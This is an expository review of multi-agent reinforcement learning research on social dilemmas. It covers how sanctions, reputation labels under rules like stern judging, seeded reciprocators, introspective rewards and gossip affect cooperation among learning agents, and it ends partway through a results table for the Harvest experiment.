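# Learned reputation and sanctioning in multi-agent social dilemmas

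## Social dilemmas, sanctions and reputation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their interests often partly conflict. A fishing fleet lasts longest if every boat limits its catch, but each boat earns most by catching more than the others. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect. Human groups manage many social dilemmas through reputation and through sanctions, which are acts that lower or raise someone's reward in response to their behaviour. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built learning agents that track reputations, fine one another or pass reward to one another, and many of these agents end up cooperating. Cases differ considerably in how much of that cooperation the agents learned and how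 much their designers built in.

### Learning agents and Markov games

A reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. It begins roughly at random and shifts towards actions that have brought more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the total future reward that follows each action in each situation and corrects the estimate a little after every step. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to explore. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly to raise expected reward. Both methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

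A Markov game extends this to several agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards, which depends on every agent's actions. In the partially observed version, an agent sees only part of the state. For example, each agent in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sees a window of 15 by 15 pixels centred on itself. A matrix game is a single table of payoffs, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) treats as a Markov game with one state that all agents fully observe.

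The simplest way to train agents in such a game is as independent learners. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment, even though they are learning too.

### Why independent learners defect

All the arithmetic uses one Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the agent that chooses the row. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) uses the same payoffs.

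| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it gains 1 by defecting whatever its partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing alone), although mutual cooperation would give both agents twice as much. The same table results if each agent starts with 1 and cooperating means giving up 1 so that the partner receives 2.

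Suppose two independent Q-learners without memory play this game, and one learner's partner currently cooperates with probability p. The learner's estimate for cooperating drifts towards 2p, and its estimate for defecting drifts towards 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 at every value of p, so the learner moves to defection. The partner does the same, p falls, and both estimates fall until each agent receives 1 per round. Nothing in either agent's experience connects its own defection with the decline, because defecting gave the higher reward at every stage.

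In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) ran independent Q-learners for 300,000 steps on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when the moves differ). The agents learned to always defect, even though they could see the previous round. The researchers also simulated a fishery in which five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The Q-learners asked for about 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. Each finished the year with 20 tons, when taking 10 tons a month would have given it 120. Independent learners also defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

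Repeated play can support cooperation, but Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, explain why it often doesn't. Agents need some memory of earlier rounds to reward cooperation or answer defection with defection. Even with memory, however, two agents that always defect are still best responses to each other, and Lerer and Peysakhovich found that this outcome can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative ones. Equilibrium theory also doesn't determine whether agents will cooperate, because under the folk theorem of repeated games, once play goes on long enough, almost any payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium payoff.

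Defection is thus the usual result for independent learners, with exceptions. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. Only three strategies can be in equilibrium with a copy of themselves here:

- always defect;
- cooperate only after mutual cooperation;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after the two players made the same move and defects after they made different ones.

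Because the agents never stop exploring, they keep switching between strategies, and for some payoffs and learning settings they spend most of their time on cooperative ones. The payoffs matter a lot. In the running game, an agent that defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, when both agents defect, before cooperation resumes. With any discounting, the gain outweighs the loss, so this equilibrium disappears. The same happens with the payoffs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, where a defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 a round later, which their discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 1.8.

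Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found another exception. They simulated 2,500 agents, each described by two numbers: the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and the chance that it does so after its partner defected. Every agent repeatedly adjusted both numbers in the direction that most improved its own payoff against the whole population. The game was the running example, with payoffs rescaled. When all agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When speeds varied, it settled near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. This happened because slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation when everyone had stopped forgiving defections, so cooperating with them still improved an agent's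 payoff. These agents knew exactly which changes would raise their payoff, whereas an agent in a simulated world has to estimate that from noisy experience.

### Fines, and who pays for them

Now suppose a defector risks a fine of 1.5, and imposing it lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.5. Before any fine, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating. If the fine follows with probability p, it lowers the defector's payoff by 1.5p on average, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 1.5p exceeds 1, which means p must be above two-thirds. If punishment is certain, an agent that defects against a cooperator ends with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

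Suppose three bystanders take turns to watch and fine. While all three do it, every defection draws a fine and the defector loses 0.5 on balance. If one stops, two defections in three draw a fine and the defector breaks even on average. If a second stops, defecting is again worth 0.5 on average. Each bystander that stops saves 0.5 whenever a defection falls in its turn, and it still benefits from whatever cooperation the others' fines secure. Punishing is therefore a contribution to a public good, and agents can free-ride on it. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* gives the standard account of this second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators who do not punish end up better off than cooperators who do. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how, in evolutionary models, cooperators who do not punish displace the punishers, which leaves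 the group open to ordinary free-riders again. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, the cooperators eventually go extinct. Learning agents can likewise stop punishing and then stop cooperating, without any births or deaths, because every fine an agent imposes lowers the reward from which it learns.

The group could fine bystanders who stop sanctioning. A rule that obliges agents to take part in sanctioning is called a metanorm, and it raises the same difficulty again, because some agent has to give up some of its own reward to impose those fines too.

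Fines also reduce the total reward. A cooperator and a defector together earn 3. Subtracting the fine and the reward the punisher gives up to impose it leaves 1, which is less than the 2 that a pair of defectors would earn. Punishment therefore improves the total only if it deters defection, so that agents seldom have to carry it out. Once everyone cooperates, agents lose nothing by being ready to punish, so they have no incentive to stop. Learning agents rarely reach full cooperation, because they sometimes defect while exploring.

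### Reciprocity, reputation and norms

Reciprocity needs no separate fine, because the penalty for defecting is that others defect in return. In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly and each responds to how the other treated it. In the running game, an agent gains 1 by switching from cooperating to defecting, and its partner's cooperation is worth 2 to it whatever it does itself (2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1). Leaving discounting aside, cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of cooperation in return by more than one half. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the general condition that the partner's responsiveness must exceed the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff its cooperation gives the partner.

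Direct reciprocity does not work among strangers who may never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps someone today receives help later from a third party who has learned of it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on what individuals remember of one another and indirect reciprocity as relying on what the group remembers. The agent still gives up 1 now to receive 2 from a later partner, but information about its help has to reach that partner.

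Reputation is usually represented by a label that summarises an agent's past conduct. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes two rules that govern behaviour. An action rule prescribes how to treat others given their reputations, and an assessment rule assigns a new reputation after each observed action. The simplest assessment rule marks cooperators as good and defectors as bad, but it also marks an agent as bad for refusing to help a known defector. More demanding rules, such as stern judging, also consider the recipient's reputation.

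Biologists often call such a pair of rules a "social norm". In research on sanctioning, the phrase usually means a shared pattern of approval and disapproval that a group's members uphold by sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways in which a norm of this second kind can help. It can change the payoffs, as the fine does when it turns a gain of 1 from defecting into a loss of 0.5. It can also select among equilibria. A repeated game has many equilibria, and a group may also have several equally workable ways to divide a job, which its members rank differently. If everyone knows which pattern the group enforces, each agent can fit its behaviour to it. The group may still settle on a bad pattern, and Vinitsky and colleagues point out that some human norms keep inefficient or discriminatory arrangements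 going.

### Clean Up, Harvest and the Coin Game

In a simulated world, an agent cooperates or defects through a whole course of behaviour, which it must first learn, rather than through a single move. Researchers call a social dilemma of this kind a sequential social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues define it for any number of agents by sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones and comparing their average returns. An agent's return must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. At least one of two temptations to defect, fear or greed, must also be present. With fear, defecting gives a higher return than cooperating when few of the others cooperate. With greed, it does so when most of them cooperate. The running Prisoner's Dilemma example has both, because defecting returns 1 rather than 0 when the other agent defects, and 3 rather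 than 2 when the other agent cooperates.

Cooperation is also hard to learn because defecting brings an immediate gain, while the harm comes much later. A learner has to trace a poor harvest back to something it did hundreds of steps earlier.

**Clean Up** is a public goods problem. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. Waste builds up in a river some distance away, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing. Agents can remove waste, but cleaning earns no reward and keeps them away from the apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, so agents have to clean it before any of them can eat.

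**Harvest** is a commons problem. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to deep reinforcement learning. Each apple again gives a reward of 1. Agents cooperate by limiting how much they eat, because apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth per step at 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, none regrow there for the rest of the episode.

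**The Coin Game** has two players on a small grid, each with its own colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich set the payoffs so that a player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, that other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore lowers the pair's total by 1. Players trained selfishly learned to grab every coin and scored about 2 points each per game, while players trained on the sum of both rewards learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged 68.

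*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in all three worlds by training the same algorithm twice, once with each agent receiving its own reward and once with all agents sharing a single reward, which removes the dilemma. The mean returns were as follows.

| World | Agents | Own reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 7 | 67 | 420 |
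| Coin Game | 2 | 39 | 164 |

Many versions of Clean Up and Harvest equip agents with a beam that they can fire at one another. Hitting an agent with the beam is called "zapping" or "tagging" it, and the designer chooses what a hit does. Perolat and colleagues used a time-out beam, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target misses apples and the shooter spends time aiming. Hughes and colleagues used a fining beam, which takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the shooter. This 50-to-1 ratio favors the punisher far more than the 3-to-1 ratio in the running example.

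With the time-out beam, plain Q-learners went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they wandered and ate what they found, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, stripped the map, and collected less than half of what they had gathered while acting at random. From around episode 1,500 they began to tag each other over scarce apples, and harvests recovered to slightly above their original level. This happened because some agents were always in time-out, so fewer were eating at any moment, and not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. With the fining beam, the plain learners of Hughes and colleagues did not reach a good outcome in either Clean Up or Harvest.

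### What agents learn and what designers fix

In any system of this kind, training changes some parts and the designers fix the others in advance. The designers decide whether the environment includes a sanctioning beam, how much reward an agent loses by using it, who can see whom, and whether reputations are displayed. They also set the reward, and they may add a pseudo-reward, a term that is not part of the game's own reward.

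When their plain learners failed, Hughes and colleagues subtracted from an agent's reward an amount proportional to how far the others' recent earnings exceeded its own, a simple model of envy. In Harvest, one such agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined those who overharvested. The agent learned when to fire and at whom. The designers supplied the fifty-to-one fining beam, a view of every player's recent earnings, and the envy motive. The plain learners had the same beam but lacked the motive, so the comparison shows that the motive was decisive. However, the fines consumed a large share of the harvest.

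*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* observes that standard models of reputation impose one assessment rule on all agents, who learn only how to act on the labels it assigns. With two labels, good and bad, agents have four options: help everyone, help no one, help only the good, or help only the bad.

Designers can even build cooperation into the learning rule. The agents of Bharadwaj and colleagues update their estimates only on steps where they all made the same move. They never learn the payoff for defecting alone, so they compare only the payoffs for mutual cooperation (2) and mutual defection (1), and cooperate. In the fishery, each agent caught the full 120 tons once they also shared a random seed that synchronized their exploration. Perolat and colleagues built much less into their tagging agents. The reward had no term for tagging, and the agents learned on their own that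 it was useful, although the designers had decided that a tagged agent disappears for 25 steps.

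## Reputation labels assigned by a fixed rule

The simplest way to give learning agents reputations is to have the environment assign public labels using a fixed assessment rule, so that the agents learn only how to act on the labels. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tried this with Q-learners in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, and much of the later work on learned reputation builds on their findings.

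In their game, ten agents meet in random pairs, and each agent can pay a cost c = 1 to give its partner a benefit b. With b = 2, the payoffs are those of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example minus 1. Partners change every round, so cooperation has to depend on indirect reciprocity. (Three of the researchers had earlier studied agents that choose their own partners.) The labels are 0 and 1, called bad and good for convenience, though nothing in the environment gives them that meaning.

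### Sixteen ways to act and sixteen ways to judge

An action rule covers four situations, because the agent's own label and its partner's can each be 0 or 1. Anastassacos and colleagues write 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and list the choices in this order: both labels 0; own label 0 and partner's 1; own label 1 and partner's 0; both labels 1. Each action rule is then a four-digit binary number, so there are 16 rules, numbered 0 to 15.

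Action rule 5 is 0101 in binary (4 + 1). An agent using it defects when both labels are 0, cooperates when only its partner's is 1, defects when only its own is 1, and cooperates when both are 1. It therefore cooperates with partners labelled 1 and defects against the rest, whatever its own label. An agent using action rule 10 (1010) does the opposite, cooperating only with partners labelled 0. Action rule 0 is "always defect" and 15 is "always cooperate".

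Assessment rules use the same code. The four situations are the combinations of the agent's action and its partner's label, and each digit is the agent's new label in one of them. Four of the 16 possible rules have names.

| Assessment rule | Defects against 0 | Defects against 1 | Cooperates with 0 | Cooperates with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
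| 9, stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11, simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Assessment rule 9 is 1001 in binary. An agent gets a 1 for cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a 0 otherwise. The rule emerged from selection and mutation in an evolutionary model by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who named it stern-judging.

Under stern judging, an agent that follows action rule 5 gets a label of 1 whoever it meets. An unconditional cooperator gets the same label as its partner, and an unconditional defector gets the opposite one. Suppose b = 5 and everyone else follows action rule 5. A lone defector that starts with a good label receives 5 from its first partner, is labelled bad for defecting, and earns nothing after that, while the others earn 4 a round from each other.

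Stern judging also belongs to the "leading eight", a set of assessment rules, each with a matching action rule, that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s as both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. (A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents playing any other strategy would do worse than the rest.) These rules can also depend on the acting agent's own label. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, under all eight an agent gets a good label for cooperating with a good partner, even if its own label was bad, and a bad label for defecting against a good partner. A good agent that refuses to help a bad one keeps its good label. The eight rules differ only in which label they assign in three cases, which together allow eight combinations: a good agent helps a bad one, a bad agent helps a bad one, or a bad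 agent refuses to help a bad one. Only stern judging and simple standing ignore the agent's own label.

Image scoring is not among them. When every agent helps only partners with good labels and the assessment ignores the agent's own label, a good label is worth exactly b in the long run, because it brings one extra act of help before the next action replaces it. With b = 5, an agent that refuses a bad partner under image scoring saves 1 but loses a label worth 5, so it does better to help bad partners too. Once agents help everyone, defectors can receive help without giving any.

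### Why ten learners failed

Anastassacos and colleagues fixed stern judging as the assessment rule and let all ten agents learn how to act. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters, and agents acted at random a tenth of the time. The researchers averaged 20 runs for each value of b. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, the agents reached only about 40 per cent cooperation. At a ratio of 5, they did hardly better than under assessment rule 0, which labels everyone bad whatever they do. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful neighbours, predict about 70 per cent for ten agents at that ratio (the paper also gives 75).

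Labels can make cooperation worthwhile, but agents can still end up all defecting. Suppose b = 5, and a share x of an agent's possible partners are discriminators, who follow action rule 5, while the rest always defect. An agent that cooperates with a good partner gives up 1 and keeps a good label, which brings in 5 next round if it then meets a discriminator. Ignoring the slight discount, cooperating is the better choice when 5x is greater than 1, meaning that more than a fifth of the others discriminate. Below that share, defecting is the best reply because too few agents act on labels for a good one to be worth giving up 1. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each should go for the stag only if the others will. Learners begin by acting more or less at random, when labels don't predict how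 others will respond, so they learn to defect first, and after that none of them has a reason to change.

The agents' limited observations may have been a further obstacle. Anastassacos and colleagues describe a learner's state as its partner's label alone, so the learner can express only four of the 16 action rules (0, 5, 10 and 15) and cannot observe its own label, which its last action has just changed. Q-learning credits an action with the immediate reward and the value of the next state, and here the next state looks the same whether or not the agent has just damaged its reputation. It is hard to see how Q-learning could attribute the later loss to the defection that caused it.

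*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of credit assignment as the central difficulty, because the return on an action arrives late and through third parties. Its learner fits a model of each other agent's behaviour and uses these models to compute how a change in its own actions would alter its reputation and then its reward. Where the best policy depended on reputations, this learner found it without seeded agents or added reward, while standard algorithms settled on the same action for every reputation. However, the other agents had fixed strategies. In one test, they were two agents already applying stern judging, so the learner was joining a working reputation system rather than helping to create one, as ten beginners would have to.

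Q-learners can sometimes learn to cooperate using labels assigned by a fixed rule. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that Q-learners who see both labels can sustain any of the leading eight rules if the discount factor exceeds c/b, labels are always visible and exploration is rare. The 2021 learners had a discount factor of 0.99 and a c/b of 0.2, which suggests that cooperation was a possible equilibrium but they failed to learn it. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that began as unconditional defectors did learn to cooperate under each of the eight rules. Geng and colleagues attribute this to chance, because agents that learn from small batches of experience get noisy estimates, which occasionally lead them to stop defecting. Their set-up differed from the 2021 one in several ways. Their agents saw both labels, and their main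 simulations used a learning rate ten times higher and reduced exploration from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but the 2021 failure now seems to be due to the particular learners and settings rather than to labels as such.

### Seeded reciprocators

Anastassacos and colleagues' own first remedy was to replace some learners with seeded agents, which never learn and follow a fixed strategy, in this case action rule 5. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, the population switched abruptly to cooperation once 20 per cent of the agents were seeded, and the same proportion sufficed in populations of other sizes. The calculation above predicts a similar threshold. In a group of ten with two seeded agents, a learner meets one of them in two rounds out of nine, so even if all the other learners defect, a good label is worth about 1.1 and costs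 1. With a single seeded agent, it is worth about 0.56.

The learners converged on action rule 5, the same strategy as the seeds. They did not become unconditional cooperators, who would lose their good label by helping a bad partner. Under assessment rule 0, the seeds made no such difference because everyone was permanently labeled bad and the seeds cooperated with nobody.

Seeds also determine what the labels mean. Stern judging works equally well with the labels reversed. If everyone follows action rule 10, all agents carry a 0, cooperate with one another, and keep their 0 by doing so. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that an evolving population of 50 under stern judging spent roughly half its time in each arrangement and cooperated in both. With seeds playing action rule 5, the reversed arrangement disappeared from the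 learners' final strategies. The learners discovered for themselves that discriminating increased their reward, but the designers had chosen which label to favour and had placed enough discriminators in the population for it to do so.

### An introspective reward

The second remedy changes the reward. Each agent receives a mixture of what it earned in the encounter, U, and what its current policy would earn against a copy of itself, S:

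R = αU + (1 − α)S

Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. An agent that always defects gets 0 when it plays a copy of itself, while an agent that cooperates with its copy gets b − c, which is 4 when b = 5 and c = 1.

The paper's formula and text give α opposite meanings. In the formula, α = 1 leaves only the game's payoff, with no introspection. The text describes α = 1 as maximum introspection, at which introspection overwhelms the game's signal and cooperation is near one half. The results fit the text, because the plain game at this ratio produced almost no cooperation, so the two weights in the formula are probably swapped. The best value of α is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

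If the weight works as the prose describes, 0.6 is a large intervention. Suppose an agent makes the same choice towards its partner as it would towards its copy. Cooperating then lowers the game's part of the reward by 0.4 × 1 and raises the introspective part by 0.6 × 4, for a net gain of 2, so the reward the agent learns from no longer contains a dilemma. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, which García co-wrote, objects to such designs in general because giving every agent the same intrinsic reward presupposes some central control over what agents want, and a designer with that much control could simply order them to cooperate.

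Even so, cooperation rose only to about 75 per cent. The agents used conditional strategies almost 90 per cent of the time, but some cooperated with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. Under stern judging, each group keeps its own label by refusing to cooperate with the other. If ten agents split evenly, only four of an agent's nine possible partners belong to its own group. Introspection doesn't favour either group, because an agent from either would cooperate with its copy and earn the same 4. Seeding a few agents can break the tie. With 5 per cent of the agents seeded and α = 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent (presumably in a larger population, since 5 per cent of ten is half an agent).

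### Uncertain incentives

In these experiments cooperation was always good for the group. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, studied agents that could not be sure of this. Two players each hold 4 coins and either keep them or put them in a pot, which the environment multiplies by a factor f and splits equally. At f = 0.5, contributing makes both players worse off. At f = 1.5 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at f = 3.5 contributing is best for both the contributor and the other player. The agents saw f with a large random error (a standard deviation of 2, when f ranged from 0.5 to 3.5).

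Among deep Q-learners, which use a small neural network instead of a table, uncertainty alone cut cooperation from 78 to 16 per cent in the dilemma and from 98 to 40 per cent in the fully cooperative game. Orzan and colleagues then added labels under stern judging, an introspective reward, or both. Without any seeded agents, the cooperation rates under uncertainty were as follows.

| Factor f | No mechanism | Labels | Introspective reward | Both |
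|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (contributing hurts both) | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.5 (dilemma) | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 (contributing helps all) | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Both the labels and the introspective reward helped where cooperation was beneficial, and the introspective reward helped more. However, much of its effect was to make agents contribute more in general, and it more than tripled contributions in the game where contributing only does harm. Combining labels with seeded agents also raised cooperation in both games. With half the population seeded, it rose to 64 per cent in the dilemma and 34 per cent in the harmful game. Adding the introspective reward to this combination reduced cooperation in the harmful game to 15 per cent.

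The designers switched the assessment rule off whenever the true f was below 1, so the labels depended on information the agents did not have. They also gave the self-encounter 90 per cent of the weight in the introspective reward.

One result from Orzan and colleagues seems to contradict Anastassacos and colleagues. When ordinary Q-learners could see f exactly, labels under stern judging were enough for stable cooperation in the dilemma, without seeds or added reward. Orzan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection in their game. That explanation is hard to accept, because the benefit-to-cost ratio was less favourable to cooperation than in the earlier study. At f = 1.5, a player who contributes 4 coins gets 3 back and gives its partner 3, so the net cost is 1 coin and the ratio is 3. The earlier learners failed at a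 ratio of 5.

The way agents were paired looks like a better explanation. Orzan and colleagues drew a pair of agents and kept them together for 200 rounds, updating the labels after every round. An agent's label then mostly reflects how it just treated its current partner, so the experiment comes close to testing direct reciprocity. The agents also explored a tenth as often as those of Anastassacos and colleagues, so fewer random defections disturbed the labels.

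### Two groups and 256 rules

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) kept the labels public and the assessment rule fixed, but divided the population into a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5. An agent knows whether its partner belongs to its own group, and the assessment rule can also depend on this. The rule has four binary digits for encounters within a group and four for encounters between groups, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They measured cooperativeness, the chance that an agent helps in a random encounter, and fairness, the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

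They identified which strategies are evolutionarily stable under each rule. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas a majority can keep cooperating while the minority defects. Some rules that judge encounters within and between groups differently support a stable outcome in which the majority cooperates only with its own members and the minority always defects. Others allow fair and general cooperation. The rules that did best on both measures used stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either one between groups.

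Smit and Santos then trained Q-learners under the best of these rules, and several of the predicted outcomes did not appear, even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. Stern judging and its close variants did produce cooperation and fairness near the predicted levels, a far better result than the 40 per cent that Anastassacos and colleagues obtained at the same ratio. A difference in the learning rule probably helped. In Smit and Santos's game, only one agent in each pair can give, and an agent that receives help credits it to its own most recent decision to give or refuse. This builds in the link between a good deed and its later reward, which ordinary Q-learning struggles to learn.

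At lower ratios, cooperation became likely only if enough learners started with Q-values that already favoured helping good agents of either group and refusing to help bad ones. This is a milder form of seeding, since these agents could unlearn this behaviour.

### When learners assign the labels

A fixed assessment rule needs some authority to apply it. Anastassacos and colleagues also tested a version without that authority. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players and gave each a label. The agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act, and they received no direct reward for judging.

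Without help, the agents learned to defect unconditionally. That made the second task harder, because labels can't distinguish between agents when all of them defect. Seeding half the population produced only 30 per cent cooperation among the learners. The introspective reward alone did better, but not reliably. With half the agents seeded and α = 0.6, cooperation reached 80 per cent, and the agents settled on action rule 5 and assessment rule 3 (image scoring) about three-quarters of the time.

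Anastassacos and colleagues call this combination a stable equilibrium. In evolutionary models it is unstable, because an agent that refuses a bad partner loses its own good label. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* also lists image scoring among the rules that earlier research found unstable. The fixed seeds may have kept the combination stable, since half the population kept discriminating regardless of what happened. Anastassacos and colleagues do not specify how the seeds judged others when it was their turn. If the seeds applied a fixed rule, the designers were still supplying half of the labels.

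Evolutionary models have the same problem. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* reports a simulation in which 50 agents under stern judging cooperated at a high rate when they could choose only among the four action rules that respond to a partner's label. When each could also choose any of the 16 assessment rules, cooperation collapsed. Two agents that act alike but judge differently earn the same payoff, so selection does not preserve a good assessment rule, and the rules drift until the labels stop supporting cooperation. Learners that receive no reward for judging face much the same problem, although the agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) learn both to assign reputations and to use them.

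## Reputations that agents form and spread themselves

When no authority assigns labels, each agent has to form its own opinion of the others, and agents that have seen different things will disagree. One disagreement can cause another. Suppose everyone uses stern judging, and agent A refuses to help B because A thinks B is bad. An onlooker who also thinks B is bad will approve of A. An onlooker who thinks B is good will mark A as bad and may then refuse to help A. Onlookers who disagree about A will judge that refusal differently too. Wu cites a result from evolutionary theory that no cooperative assessment rule is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent.

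Gossip, in which agents tell each other what they think of third parties, can restore agreement among them. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses a model in which agents alternate between observing others privately and gossiping about them. Each agent relies on its own observations when there is no gossip, while unlimited gossip leads all agents to the same opinions, as if reputations were public. More gossip makes agents agree more often but leaves the average reputation unchanged.

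Three systems from 2025 and 2026 give learning agents private opinions of this kind, but they differ in how much the designers fix. In Gossip Agents, a fixed rule governs both how agents judge and how they combine opinions. LR2 agents learn how to judge. COOPER agents learn both how to judge and how to interpret the opinions they hear.

### Gossip with fixed rules

In Gossip Agents, every agent holds an opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. When an agent sees another do something that the assessment rule counts as good or bad, it receives a signal of 1 or −1 and updates its opinion:

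new opinion = α × old opinion + (1 − α) × signal

An agent that sees nothing relevant keeps its opinion unchanged. Each agent then averages its opinions with those of all agents within a set distance, called the broadcast radius. At radius 0 agents don't share their opinions, and at an infinite radius every agent shares its opinions with all the others.

This is a form of DeGroot averaging, in which agents repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. Suppose three agents are in a line and hear only their immediate neighbours. The middle one has an opinion of 1 about a fourth agent, and the other two have an opinion of 0. After one exchange with equal weights, the outer agents are at 0.5 and the middle one is at 0.33. Their opinions are closer together, but the average has risen from 0.33 to 0.44 because two other agents heard the middle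 one, while only one heard each of the outer agents. Well-connected agents therefore have more influence on the consensus, whether or not they are right.

An agent's reputation is the average of the whole population's opinions of it, smoothed over recent updates. The agent's reward at each step is the game's payoff plus this reputation. A smaller radius limits the information that agents have about others, but even at radius 0, an agent's reward depends on what everyone thinks of it.

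Wu first tested the system on the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Fifteen deep Q-learners played in random groups of five. Each made one move against all four others in its group and received the average payoff. An observer approved of anyone who cooperated. It disapproved of a defector if it was itself cooperating, and made no judgement if both defected. The agents consistently defected without reputation, but cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds with it, whether the radius was 5, 10 or infinite. Wu reports no run of this game at radius 0.

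The agents cooperated because, once reputations had settled, the reward they were learning from no longer contained a dilemma. An agent that always cooperates has a reputation near 1, so among cooperators it receives 2 + 1 = 3 a round. A constant defector among cooperators has a reputation near −1 and receives 3 − 1 = 2. If everyone else defects, a cooperator receives 0 + 1 = 1, and a defector receives 1 + 0 = 1 because nobody judges it. Over the long run, cooperating therefore never brings less reward than defecting, and it brings more if some of the others cooperate. The agents still had to learn that defecting now would lower their reward later.

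The second test was Harvest, with ten agents and a time-out beam. Here the assessment rule had three parts:

- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in the observer's view loses standing, and one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it gains standing.
- If the observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view loses standing.
- An agent that fires the beam at anyone whose reputation is not negative loses standing, but firing at an agent with a negative reputation carries no penalty.

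Agents saw others in yellow or red according to their own opinion of them. The results were as follows.

| | No reputation | Radius 0 | Radius 5 | Infinite radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
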